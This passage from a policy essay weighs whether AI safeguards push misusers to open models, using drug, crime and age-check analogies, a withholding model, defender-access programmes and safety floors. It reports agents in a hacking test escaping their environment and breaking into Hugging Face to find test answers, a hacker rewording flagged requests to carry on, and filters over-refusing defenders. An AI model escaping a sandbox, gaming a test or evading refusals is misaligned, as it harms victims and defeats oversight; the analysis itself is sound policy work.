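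The company also used a small model from another developer to suggest replies for its human staff, and a third model to edit pictures. It apparently chose each model because it suited the task, not to avoid Claude's safeguards. If Anthropic's bans disrupted its work enough, the company could probably use an open model for the conversations too, since flirting by text doesn't require a top model.

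Propagandists could switch just as easily. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, describes Russian users who hid their location while promoting a dubious think tank. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian one ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre hired local researchers who apparently didn't know who they were working for, and that they wrote much of what it published themselves, so losing ChatGPT would have inconvenienced the campaign but not ended it.

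Propagandists rarely lack text. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified attracted hardly any readers. The campaigns that reached real audiences mostly used state radio, television and news agencies. A somewhat worse model would have made very little difference to either kind of campaign.

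Some propagandists move between closed services instead. Anthropic discovered a campaign in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's service. Opening another account or trying another company is often less work than running one's own model. Such moves add to the misuse of unassured models only if the second company's model is unassured.

### What happened in other markets

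Nobody has measured how many misusers leave closed models when safeguards improve. Economists and criminologists have measured similar responses in markets where restrictions covered one option but left a substitute available, but they had data on both options. A death certificate, for example, records an overdose whether the drug came from a pharmacy or a dealer.

#### OxyContin and heroin

The most discouraging example is OxyContin, a prescription painkiller that many Americans misused. In August 2010 its maker replaced it with a version that was harder to crush, and therefore harder to snort or inject. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked for the month when trends in drug use and deaths changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising that August, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. They rose faster in places where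 heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. Total deaths from the two didn't fall, because a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reached a similar conclusion by comparing states. OxyContin misuse fell most in the states where it had been most common, and heroin deaths rose most in those states. A 2017 working version estimated that the change in the pill could explain up to 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths since 2010.

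In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (2021), Powell and Pacula found that the states most affected by the reformulation later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl and even from cocaine. They argue that the new customers helped the illegal market grow. Similarly, people leaving closed AI models could create a bigger market for uncensored ones, and someone could then build better tools to serve it.

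The new OxyContin resembles a model with better safeguards, because it still worked for patients but was less useful to people who misused it, and a more dangerous substitute was available. But people addicted to opioids suffer badly if they stop, whereas a scammer who loses access to Claude can give up or do the work by hand. That should make displacement weaker for AI. On the other hand, open models are easier to get than heroin, because anyone with an internet connection can download one without needing a dealer. It's unclear which difference matters more, but the results by region suggest that displacement will increase as good substitutes become easier to get.

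#### Age checks on pornography

Several US states have passed laws that require age checks on pornographic websites. These laws are a closer match in one respect, because some sites ignore them and users can switch to those sites easily and for free. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in those states with a weighted mix of searches in other states that had followed the same trend before the laws.

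Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48.1%. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 23.6%.

The study suggests that many people will switch quickly when an uncontrolled site offers much the same thing without asking for identification, but it doesn't show that nearly everyone moved. If the compliant site had 100 searches before the law and the other site had 50, the first would have lost 51 and the second gained about 24. Searches also aren't the same as visits, and some people may have moved to other sites.

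A cheap open model is about as useful as Claude for writing scam messages, but it may not be for attacking a well-defended company. The rise in VPN searches also resembles what Anthropic and Google describe, since many people would rather get around a control than settle for a different product.

#### Burglary and street crime

Criminals often don't move when the police or a landlord makes one place harder to rob. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and surveillance. These contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for example to another place, time or type of offence. Displacement appeared in 26% of them.

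The opposite effect, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, appeared in 27%. Crime also fell in places or at times that the measure didn't cover, perhaps because offenders weren't sure where it ended. Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the crime prevented with the crime that moved nearby. In those, any crime that moved tended to cancel only part of the gain.

This is encouraging for safeguards against casual misuse. Much crime depends on a convenient opportunity, and a teenager who would use a phone app to make a fake nude of a classmate may not bother to install a model. One company's better safeguards could also help others. For example, OpenAI's tip about Kenya helped Anthropic close an account on a different service.

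But a burglar has to travel to a new neighbourhood and learn its risks, while someone misusing AI can switch models without going anywhere. One person can also write a tool that moves thousands of others to a new model, and burglars have no equivalent when a street gets better lighting. The criminologists could also have missed crime that moved to places they didn't study, just as a company with a closed model can't observe people who have stopped using it.

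#### Carbon leakage

In the climate studies, production that moved to exempt firms usually cancelled only part of the cut in emissions. Factories take years to relocate, and power lines limit how much electricity a state can import. Software has no comparable barrier, so once an open model is good enough for a task, misuse could move to it faster than emissions move to exempt firms. But factory owners move if it is cheaper, whereas many misusers act on impulse or keep using the model they already know.

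### Who is likely to move

The evidence suggests that people's choice of model depends more on what they want to do with AI than on how bad their intentions are. These are judgements, and the ones about hackers could soon be out of date.

| Misuser | Why they use closed models now | Likely response to stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People who make sexual images of children | Many don't | Little change |
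| People who casually fake sexual images of others | The tool is in an app they already have | Many stop, and some find another app |
| Scammers and propagandists | The models rarely refuse, and new accounts are easy to get | Switch with little loss of quality, if bans become a serious nuisance |
| Hackers who depend on the model's skill | Closed models do difficult work better | Steal access or try other closed models, then switch as open ones improve |
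| State-backed groups | They want the best tool for each job | Use both kinds of model |
| Researchers doing risky biology | Convenience, and help with routine work | Send refused requests elsewhere, or use a weaker model |

Bans and refusals probably affect these groups differently. A refusal gives a hacker or biologist a reason to take that one request to another model. Models seldom refuse scammers' requests, so scammers will move only if account bans keep interrupting their work. Identity checks could drive away people who want secrecy, even if the model would answer all their questions.

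Guru and colleagues found only a weak link between a hacker's technical skill and the rest of their risk score. The correlation was 0.28, which means skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. So the hackers best able to switch to running a large open model may not be the most harmful ones, and some of the most harmful may depend on a closed company's service. But Claude graded the hackers' skill, and the sample included only people Anthropic had caught.

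Skill will also matter less as others package open models into ready-made tools. Xanthorox's sellers used commercial models for their product in early 2026. If the next such product runs well on GLM-5.3 and its successors, its customers will move to open models without having to learn anything.

### How to find out

The most useful data would come from starting with victims and tracing each crime back to the model. When a security firm or police force investigates a crime, it could record which model the criminal used, if any, and how sure the investigators are. The model would often be unknown, as it was in Google's unexplained attack. But a few hundred such records would still be better evidence of how misuse is split between assured and unassured models than thousands of bans by a single company.

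Several other measurements would help:

- **How much misuse closed companies miss.** Suppose the police identify 50 criminal groups that used Claude, and Anthropic had already banned 10 of them. That would suggest that Anthropic catches about 20%, as long as the police don't find these groups through Anthropic's own tips.
- **What happens when safeguards change.** A company could publish the date on which it tightened a filter, and companies that host open models could check whether similar requests increased afterwards. If malicious requests on the closed model fell by 1,000 a day and rose by 300 on the open ones, about 30% would have moved to places that somebody can see. Comparing the change with requests the filter didn't cover would help to rule out ordinary growth.
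- **What banned users do next.** Companies could share enough information to recognise the same group on another service, including services that host open models. Anthropic and OpenAI already do some of this.
- **Demand for uncensored models.** Downloads are a crude measure, but a sudden rise just after a closed model became stricter would be suggestive, especially if downloads of ordinary models didn't rise too.

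None of these would directly measure what people do on their own machines. To estimate that, researchers would have to look at harm from all sources, such as reported fraud losses or the number of fake images that charities find. If a closed company blocked a type of scam and total losses from that scam didn't fall, the scammers may have moved to another model, or the company's model may never have helped them much.

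## Who is delayed when only the strongest models are restricted?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the company's security staff had to work out what the agents had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the staff first sent a log of more than 17,000 events to closed commercial models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days, and the passwords and keys in the log never left the company's systems.

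OpenAI (2026) reported that the attack came from agents running on its own closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, during an internal test of the models' hacking ability. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, so safeguards on closed models hindered the defenders but not the attackers.

A restriction pushed a customer from closed models to an open one, which is displacement. But this move probably reduced harm, because the staff used the open model to understand a break-in. The harm per use (ru) in the break-even formula would be below zero for their requests. The restriction delayed them, and the delay would have been longer at a company that couldn't run a large model itself.

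This account comes from one company, whose business depends on open models. Hugging Face didn't name the models that failed, though *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. Nobody ran the same analysis on a closed model with its filters off, so we can't tell how much GLM-5.2 itself contributed.

### Two readings of the case

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks the case shows why defenders need open models. He says that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that open source is the fastest way to give everyone the same capabilities (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). According to The Next Web, he also argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

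Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls that overstated. He told The Next Web that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He also said the industry shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities.

Delangue and Papadatos mostly disagree about how quickly defenders can use a model to protect their systems. Hugging Face employs AI engineers and owns suitable machines, so it could switch models during an attack. A hospital may have neither. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a hospital could download the model for free and still be unable to use it. Delangue's argument is strongest for security firms and large technology companies, which can also protect their customers. Papadatos is probably right about most organisations that ransomware crews attack.

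### Why filters block defenders

Analysing an attack and carrying one out can involve the same code. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that nobody can tell legitimate security work from criminal hacking without knowing the user's intent. Uren describes an unskilled hacker who claimed to be doing authorised security tests and used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and carried on.

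Even an accurate filter will mostly block honest people if criminals are rare. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with attack code and 10 of them are criminals. A filter that blocks 90% of the criminals and 5% of everyone else will stop 9 criminals and about 50 defenders, researchers and students. These legitimate users make up about 85% of the people blocked, and some of them will try an open model next.

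David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, drew a broader conclusion from the Hugging Face case, writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. These are anecdotes, and nobody has published figures for how often closed models refuse legitimate security work or how many users then leave.

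Hugging Face didn't go as far as Sacks. It said the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised companies to have a tested model of their own ready before an attack. Uren's unskilled hacker is also evidence against Sacks's view, because the model did much of the technical work the hacker couldn't do. Someone like that might achieve very little if every capable model refused to help. But Uren thinks such hackers could now use an open model instead, and that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems.

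### Who finds a substitute first

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that already has a powerful model, useful to both attackers and defenders. The developer can choose one of four policies:

- controlled access, in which people use the model through a service that the developer can monitor and switch off
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and everyone can download it later
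- immediate release of the weights with safeguards trained in
- immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions

Withholding a model affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, might steal the weights, distil a hosted version, buy access through a reseller or use a foreign model instead. Many ordinary defenders lack these options. Opportunistic attackers would misuse a model only if it were easy to get.

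Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. If a group's rate is λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years. The baseline rates, which are assumed rather than measured, are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. At these rates, sophisticated adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17.

The model then adds up how long each group can expect to have the capability under restriction, counting later years for less:

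access = λ / [ρ × (λ + ρ)]

Commey sets the discount rate, ρ, at 0.35 a year. Someone who had the model from the start would get 1/ρ, or about 2.86 discounted years of access. Under restriction, adversaries get 2.09 and defenders get 1.90, so adversaries lose 0.77 and defenders lose 0.95. Since access rises with λ, restriction gives adversaries an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

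#### Why that alone doesn't favour release

Release would also help people who had no substitute. After one year of restriction, the chance that a group still lacks a substitute is e^(−λ), which is 39% for the sophisticated adversaries and 50% for the defenders. Releasing the model would therefore add more to the defenders' expected capability if it were equally useful to both. But for opportunistic attackers, whose λ may be close to zero, the chance is nearly 100%, so they would gain the most from release. This group includes people like the casual users who used Grok to undress women in photographs.

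A model can also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them. Release, which can't be reversed, then adds 0.68 units of capability to the adversaries after a year and 0.61 to the defenders.

The rates are also less independent than Commey's model assumes. When Z.ai publishes a capable AI model, attackers, defenders and opportunists can all download it on the same day. Commey acknowledges excluding shared events like this. If most people get their substitute from a public release, attackers gain a head start only through private routes such as theft and resellers, or by putting the new AI model to use faster. Their advantage over defenders could then be smaller than the formula suggests. Opportunistic attackers would also wait only a few months for a substitute,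 so restriction would prevent less of their misuse.

### Can selected defenders act in time?

A developer might give selected defenders the model first to try to help them without helping attackers. This gives the defenders a head start only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that defenders finish in a short interval dt around time t is μ × e^(−μt) × dt. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up every moment from 0 to τ gives:

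chance of a head start = ∫ μ × e^(−(μ+λ)t) dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The second is the chance that somebody finishes within the window.

Suppose adversaries need an average of 5.5 months, the midpoint of the UK AISI's 4 to 7 month estimate of the capability lag in hacking. That makes λ about 2.2 a year.

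| Average time to deploy protection | Chance with a two-week window | Chance with a one-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (μ = 26) | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| About 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Extending the one-year window wouldn't help the slowest defenders much. Even with no time limit, their chance of success would rise only from 0.17 to 0.19, because attackers usually finish first. Doubling these defenders' speed would help more, raising their chance within one year to 0.30. Halving the speed at which attackers find a substitute would raise it only to 0.25.

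These are not forecasts. Commey warns that the lag isn't the time an attacker needs to get a usable substitute. A thief with a stolen account might need a day, while a criminal who has to learn to run a large model might need much longer than 5.5 months. Late protection still prevents some attacks, though it gives defenders no head start.

Z.ai's two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights was a limited version of such a window. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai was already selling access to the model through its own service. Attackers could therefore try the model before its weights came out, though only where Z.ai could monitor them.

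### Which policy comes out best?

Commey scores each policy by adding the benefits of access and subtracting misuse, any permanent losses, and the harm done when attackers' capabilities exceed defenders'. Under the baseline assumptions, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, slightly ahead of open weights with safeguards. Commey advises against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

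Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Commey varied 13 of them together and calculated the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations. A second run used wider ranges for the same assumptions.

| Policy | Best at this share of points, main ranges | Best at this share of points, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
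| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

In a third run with narrower ranges, controlled access was best at 7.7% of points and minimally restricted weights at 0.5%. Whether controlled access is rarely the best option or one of the two leading ones therefore depends on which values the analyst considers plausible. The percentages are shares of points, so a figure of 43.6% doesn't mean that open release with safeguards has a 43.6% chance of being right.

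The results are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Within the main ranges, controlled access won at 2.5% of points in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Its share fell from 31.5% in the quarter where the assumed benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, were smallest to 6.5% where they were largest. How quickly adversaries find substitutes mattered less than either. Controlled access won at 25.3% of points in the quarter where they were slowest and 12.9% where they were fastest.

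Whether restricting a model is worthwhile therefore depends on how many people would misuse it only if it were easy to get, which is one of the hardest things to measure.

Developers may not choose the policy that is best for everyone else. Commey points out that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue whether or not it delays any attackers. He also notes that an open developer can gain customers while other people are harmed by misuse.

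### Why removable safeguards can still be worthwhile

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from any open model. Safeguards still come out ahead if they deter enough opportunistic misuse to make up for the trouble they cause legitimate users. Ignoring one-time costs, the comparison is:

yearly gain from safeguards = misuse deterred − defensive work lost − other benefits lost

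In the baseline, opportunistic misuse of an unrestricted model reduces welfare by 0.62 units a year. Safeguards deter 62% of this misuse, which prevents 0.38 units of that loss. They also make defensive work 13% less effective. If a unit of defensive capability prevents a unit of harm, the baseline values imply that this work is worth 1.5 units, so safeguards reduce its value by 0.20. They reduce other benefits by another 0.06, which leaves a net gain of about 0.13 units a year. Under these assumptions, safeguards would be worthwhile as long as they deterred more than about 41% of opportunistic misuse.

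That deterrence could shrink once someone uploads an uncensored copy that runs on an ordinary computer, because a casual misuser then only has to find it. The safeguards may therefore work best in the first weeks after a release, and on models too large for most people to run.

### Who has got access to the strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI both give selected defenders more than they give the public, but they select them differently.

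Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools. The first 200 partners would be at most 0.2% of that group. But many of them make software that others use, so fixing one company's code can protect millions of people who don't use the model themselves.

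OpenAI chose to give more people access and verify their identities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported a plan to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for teams that find and fix flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the level of access changed what a user could do in May:

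- An ordinary GPT-5.5 user who asked for a working demonstration of a published software flaw got a refusal and an offer of safer help.
- A verified defender got the demonstration code, but the model refused to run it against a live website.
- A user of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised security work, could run it against a live target.

The third version was mainly more permissive, not more capable. OpenAI required stronger identity checks for it and monitored its use. This approach addresses the problem Uren describes, because the company learns something about the user before deciding what the model may do. It also gives criminals a reason to steal a verified defender's account, so OpenAI requires extra account security.

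### What the defenders fixed

Project Glasswing's partners found the first 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. But there is no public count of all the flaws the partners have fixed, because companies often repair their own software without announcing it.

The public figures cover a separate effort in which Anthropic scans open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers. As of November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws. It had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects, which had fixed 629 of the reported flaws, or about 12%.

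In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September, while the list of possible flaws had grown by almost 12,000. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), this count is lower than Anthropic's 629 because VulnCheck used the status in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas Anthropic includes every flaw for which a project has released a fix, whether or not the project replied to the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and ended its review with an advertisement. On either count, projects haven't yet fixed most of the reported flaws.

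Some reports were also wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports by early November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and the other 6 were of low severity.

Accurate reports can be overwhelming too. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes how the hobbyist who maintains radare2, a program for analysing software, received 372 reports in one email and found no false positives among them. The project's policy is to fix and disclose known flaws within 24 hours. If each fix took an hour, all 372 would take more than nine weeks of full-time work. Firefox's 271 fixes took more than 100 developers about two months.

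Companies that own their code can fix flaws faster than open-source projects can. In three weeks, business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. At that point, open-source projects had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, though many of those reports were recent. The comparison suggests that having the strongest model matters less than having people who can check and install the fixes.

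Most volunteer projects therefore have a low μ in the window formula. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. But that average can include only flaws already patched, and users still have to install the update.

It's hard to tell whether Glasswing has prevented many attacks. VulnCheck found evidence of attackers exploiting only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may never have wanted to use them.

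### Who was left out

Some of the organisations outside these programmes were obvious candidates for access. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency was still negotiating terms for Mythos Preview in June. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted programme only after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

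Academics can also struggle to qualify. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer special access for research on defence, but people who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. These researchers could tell others what attackers can do with a new model, but without access they may have to study an open model instead.

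Defenders can sometimes benefit from a restricted model without using it themselves. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes a free scanner, launched by Anthropic in October, that uses Mythos and other Claude models to search open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Maintainers receive reports and proposed fixes without direct access to Mythos. Z.ai offers a similar service with a GLM model, according to Axios. These scanners help volunteer maintainers without giving attackers a stronger model, but they also give the volunteers more reports to check.

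But a scanner wouldn't have helped Hugging Face read its attack log. For emergencies like that, Commey suggests either a tested model that the organisation runs itself or a mode in which a provider relaxes its filters for identified responders and records everything they do. An organisation would need to arrange either one in advance. If it relied on the second, it would also need approval from each provider whose models it might use, because OpenAI's approval doesn't relax Claude's filters.

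## What could make the unassured tier safer?

Harvey built its legal tool on Kimi K3, so the tool's safety depends on both Moonshot, which trained the model, and Harvey, which adapted it and decides which checks to run. To make such tools safer, a government could set a safety floor, a minimum requirement for every model of a given capability, whatever its price or form of release. It would have to decide whether the floor applied to the model's developer, the firm that adapts it, or both.

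### Who should have to meet the floor?

The firm might seem the natural choice, because it knows whether the model will draft contracts or read X-rays. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this can go wrong. In their game, a developer and a firm first agree how to split the revenue from a product. The developer then builds a model with safety level β0, and the firm improves it to β1, the safety of the finished product. Customers pay more for a safer product, but each extra unit of safety work costs more than the last. The two profits are:

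developer's profit = δ × r × β1 − c0 × β0²

firm's profit = (1 − δ) × r × β1 − c1 × (β1 − β0)²

Here r is what customers pay for each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of the revenue, and c0 and c1 determine how expensive safety work is for each company.

Suppose r, c0 and c1 all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without any rules, each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product's safety is 0.5. A regulator then requires the firm's product to reach 0.49, which it already does. The developer can now stop its own safety work and leave all of it to the firm, which has to reach 0.49 or stop selling. The firm complies because it still makes a tiny profit, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

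| | Safety added by developer | Safety added by firm | Final safety | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the firm only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the firm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A drop of 0.01 is small, but any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 for the firm alone would also lower safety, in the worst case by almost a quarter. A floor below 0.375 would change nothing. One above 0.5 would raise safety, but the developer would do only enough work to keep the firm from giving up. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor lowers safety in this game however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

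With safety floors for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. Without a rule, each company pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only half of the extra revenue, so it does too little. Each would do more if it could be sure the other would too, and the law can guarantee that. This may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues also give an example with one developer and three firms, in which safety and performance are separate. On an arbitrary scale, a floor of 1.2 for the firms alone made two of the three products less safe and lowered the total. A floor for the developer alone made all three slightly safer. Floors of 0.8 for the developer and 1.2 for the firms kept that improvement and also raised the safety of the least safe product, without reducing performance.

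The backfire doesn't occur in Tsoy's model, because the provider does its safety work before it negotiates its fee. If it left more safety work to the firms, they would pay it less. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies have agreed on the split before the developer chooses its effort, so the developer can cut that effort and keep the same share.

The game is about harms that customers will pay to avoid. It doesn't cover a scammer with a downloaded model, who isn't selling a safer product to anyone and will ignore the floor. A floor on the firm can also backfire only if the developer shares in the firm's revenue. A developer that gives its weights away gets no share, so in the game it does no safety work, and a floor on the firm can't reduce that. For free models, the case for a floor on developers is that they otherwise have little financial reason to make their models safe.

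### Should open models be exempt?

Some laws relax the rules for open models in order to encourage developers to release them. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, examine when this works. A developer chooses how open to make its model, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model falls short of a threshold θ, the developer pays a cost p, which can represent the duties that open models escape. It opens the model up to the threshold only if:

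p > θ × (α0 + δ × α1 − ε × α1 − c × α1)

Here α0 is the model's initial performance and α1 is its performance after a firm fine-tunes it. The developer spends more to prepare an open release when the model is better (α0), and it gives up revenue (δ × α1). In return, it gains reputation (ε × α1) and saves on running the model for customers (c × α1).

As an invented example, suppose that δ is 0.5, ε is 0.15, c is 0.01 and fine-tuning adds nothing. With a threshold of 0.5, the developer of a model with a performance of 1 will open it if the duties cost more than 0.67, but the developer of a model with a performance of 5 will do so only if they cost more than 3.35. An exemption that persuades the developer of a mediocre model to open it may therefore not persuade the developer of an excellent one, who will pay for the duties and keep the model closed. If the threshold and the cost are both too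 high, the developer may not release the model at all.

Qiu and colleagues don't measure safety, though they say a regulator should consider the risks of more capable models. Their result is mildly reassuring because an exemption mostly attracts weaker models, which can do less damage. But the exemption also rewards a developer for giving up control of a model and skipping the safety paperwork.

The EU's AI Act limits its exemption for this reason. Developers of free, open models are exempt from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Tse and colleagues note that developers of open models with systemic risk must still evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

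A threshold based on computing power can miss dangerous models. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score at building attacks, yet according to Cornelißen both models have the same base, and the whole gain came from further training. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk for reasons other than computing power, but it has to notice the danger first.

### Developers: test first, release in stages

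Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but withheld the weights. It wrote in the model card that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai then tested the model with selected security partners, strengthened its safeguards, and released the weights on August 28. Cornelißen points out that outsiders can't judge what Z.ai achieved in those two weeks. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people would use or modify the model after release.

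The delay did give Z.ai a last chance to change its mind. Suppose two weeks of testing had a 5% chance of revealing a danger that would cost the world $1 billion. The delay would then be worth $50 million on average, probably far more than it cost Z.ai in lost business. But this assumes Z.ai would have cancelled the release after finding the danger, even though other people would have borne most of the $1 billion cost.

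Tse and colleagues' framework, published in November, says when a developer should cancel. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green.** The risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow.** The risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as releasing the model in stages or giving it only to vetted researchers.
- **Red.** The model has crossed a "red line" for a danger such as biological weapons, and the developer suspends the release.

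To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do without safeguards, and how well society could cope. An open model should move out of the green zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't step in later. Developers should also repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training, a requirement that would have covered the change from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

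The framework has no formula for combining the four considerations, so two careful people could put the same model in different zones. It also recommends the most testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and much less for those well behind. If closed models improve quickly, an open model could be well behind them and still be more dangerous than anything people could download a year earlier. The red lines should catch the worst cases, but only if the developer tests for them honestly.

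Testing and staged release have broad support. Tse and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute and the US company Thinking Machines Lab as supporting gradual release. Some of Z.ai's competitors would go further. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the model's launch by warning about open models that are nearly as good at hacking as the best models. OpenAI would gain commercially from limits on such models.

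The framework is voluntary, so it doesn't constrain developers that don't want to use it. One careless release can undo the benefit of several other developers' restraint.

### Hosts and model-sharing sites

Once the weights are public, the companies that store or run the model have more control over it than its developer does. Tse and colleagues suggest that these companies check customers' identities and monitor use, as the host of a closed model can.

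Z.ai makes a small attempt to improve safety through its licence for GLM-5.3. Cornelißen explains that companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $10 billion over twelve months must pass a safety review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause applies to the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams and reputations to protect. It doesn't cover small hosts, including any that specialise in uncensored models. It also doesn't apply to the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which has a standard permissive licence.

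A legal duty could cover every host in a country, whatever the model's licence said. It would work best for the largest models, because few people can run those at home. The full version of GLM-5.3 takes up about 1,500 gigabytes. The most compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes but loses a lot of quality. A mid-sized version just fits on a desktop computer that costs about €10,000. A casual misuser would therefore probably need a host, while a criminal group could afford the computer. As smaller models improve, fewer misusers will need a host.

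Sharing sites are a weaker point of control, because the models they delete often remain available elsewhere. Tse and colleagues note that the original licence's restrictions also tend to disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads it again.

Governments can also act against the finished app. An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which also covers AI-generated sexual images of children, began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, 2026). Regulators can find an app that advertises to teenagers, whether its model is open or closed, but they will find it much harder to catch someone who makes the same pictures on a home computer.

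### Liability for the firms that use a model

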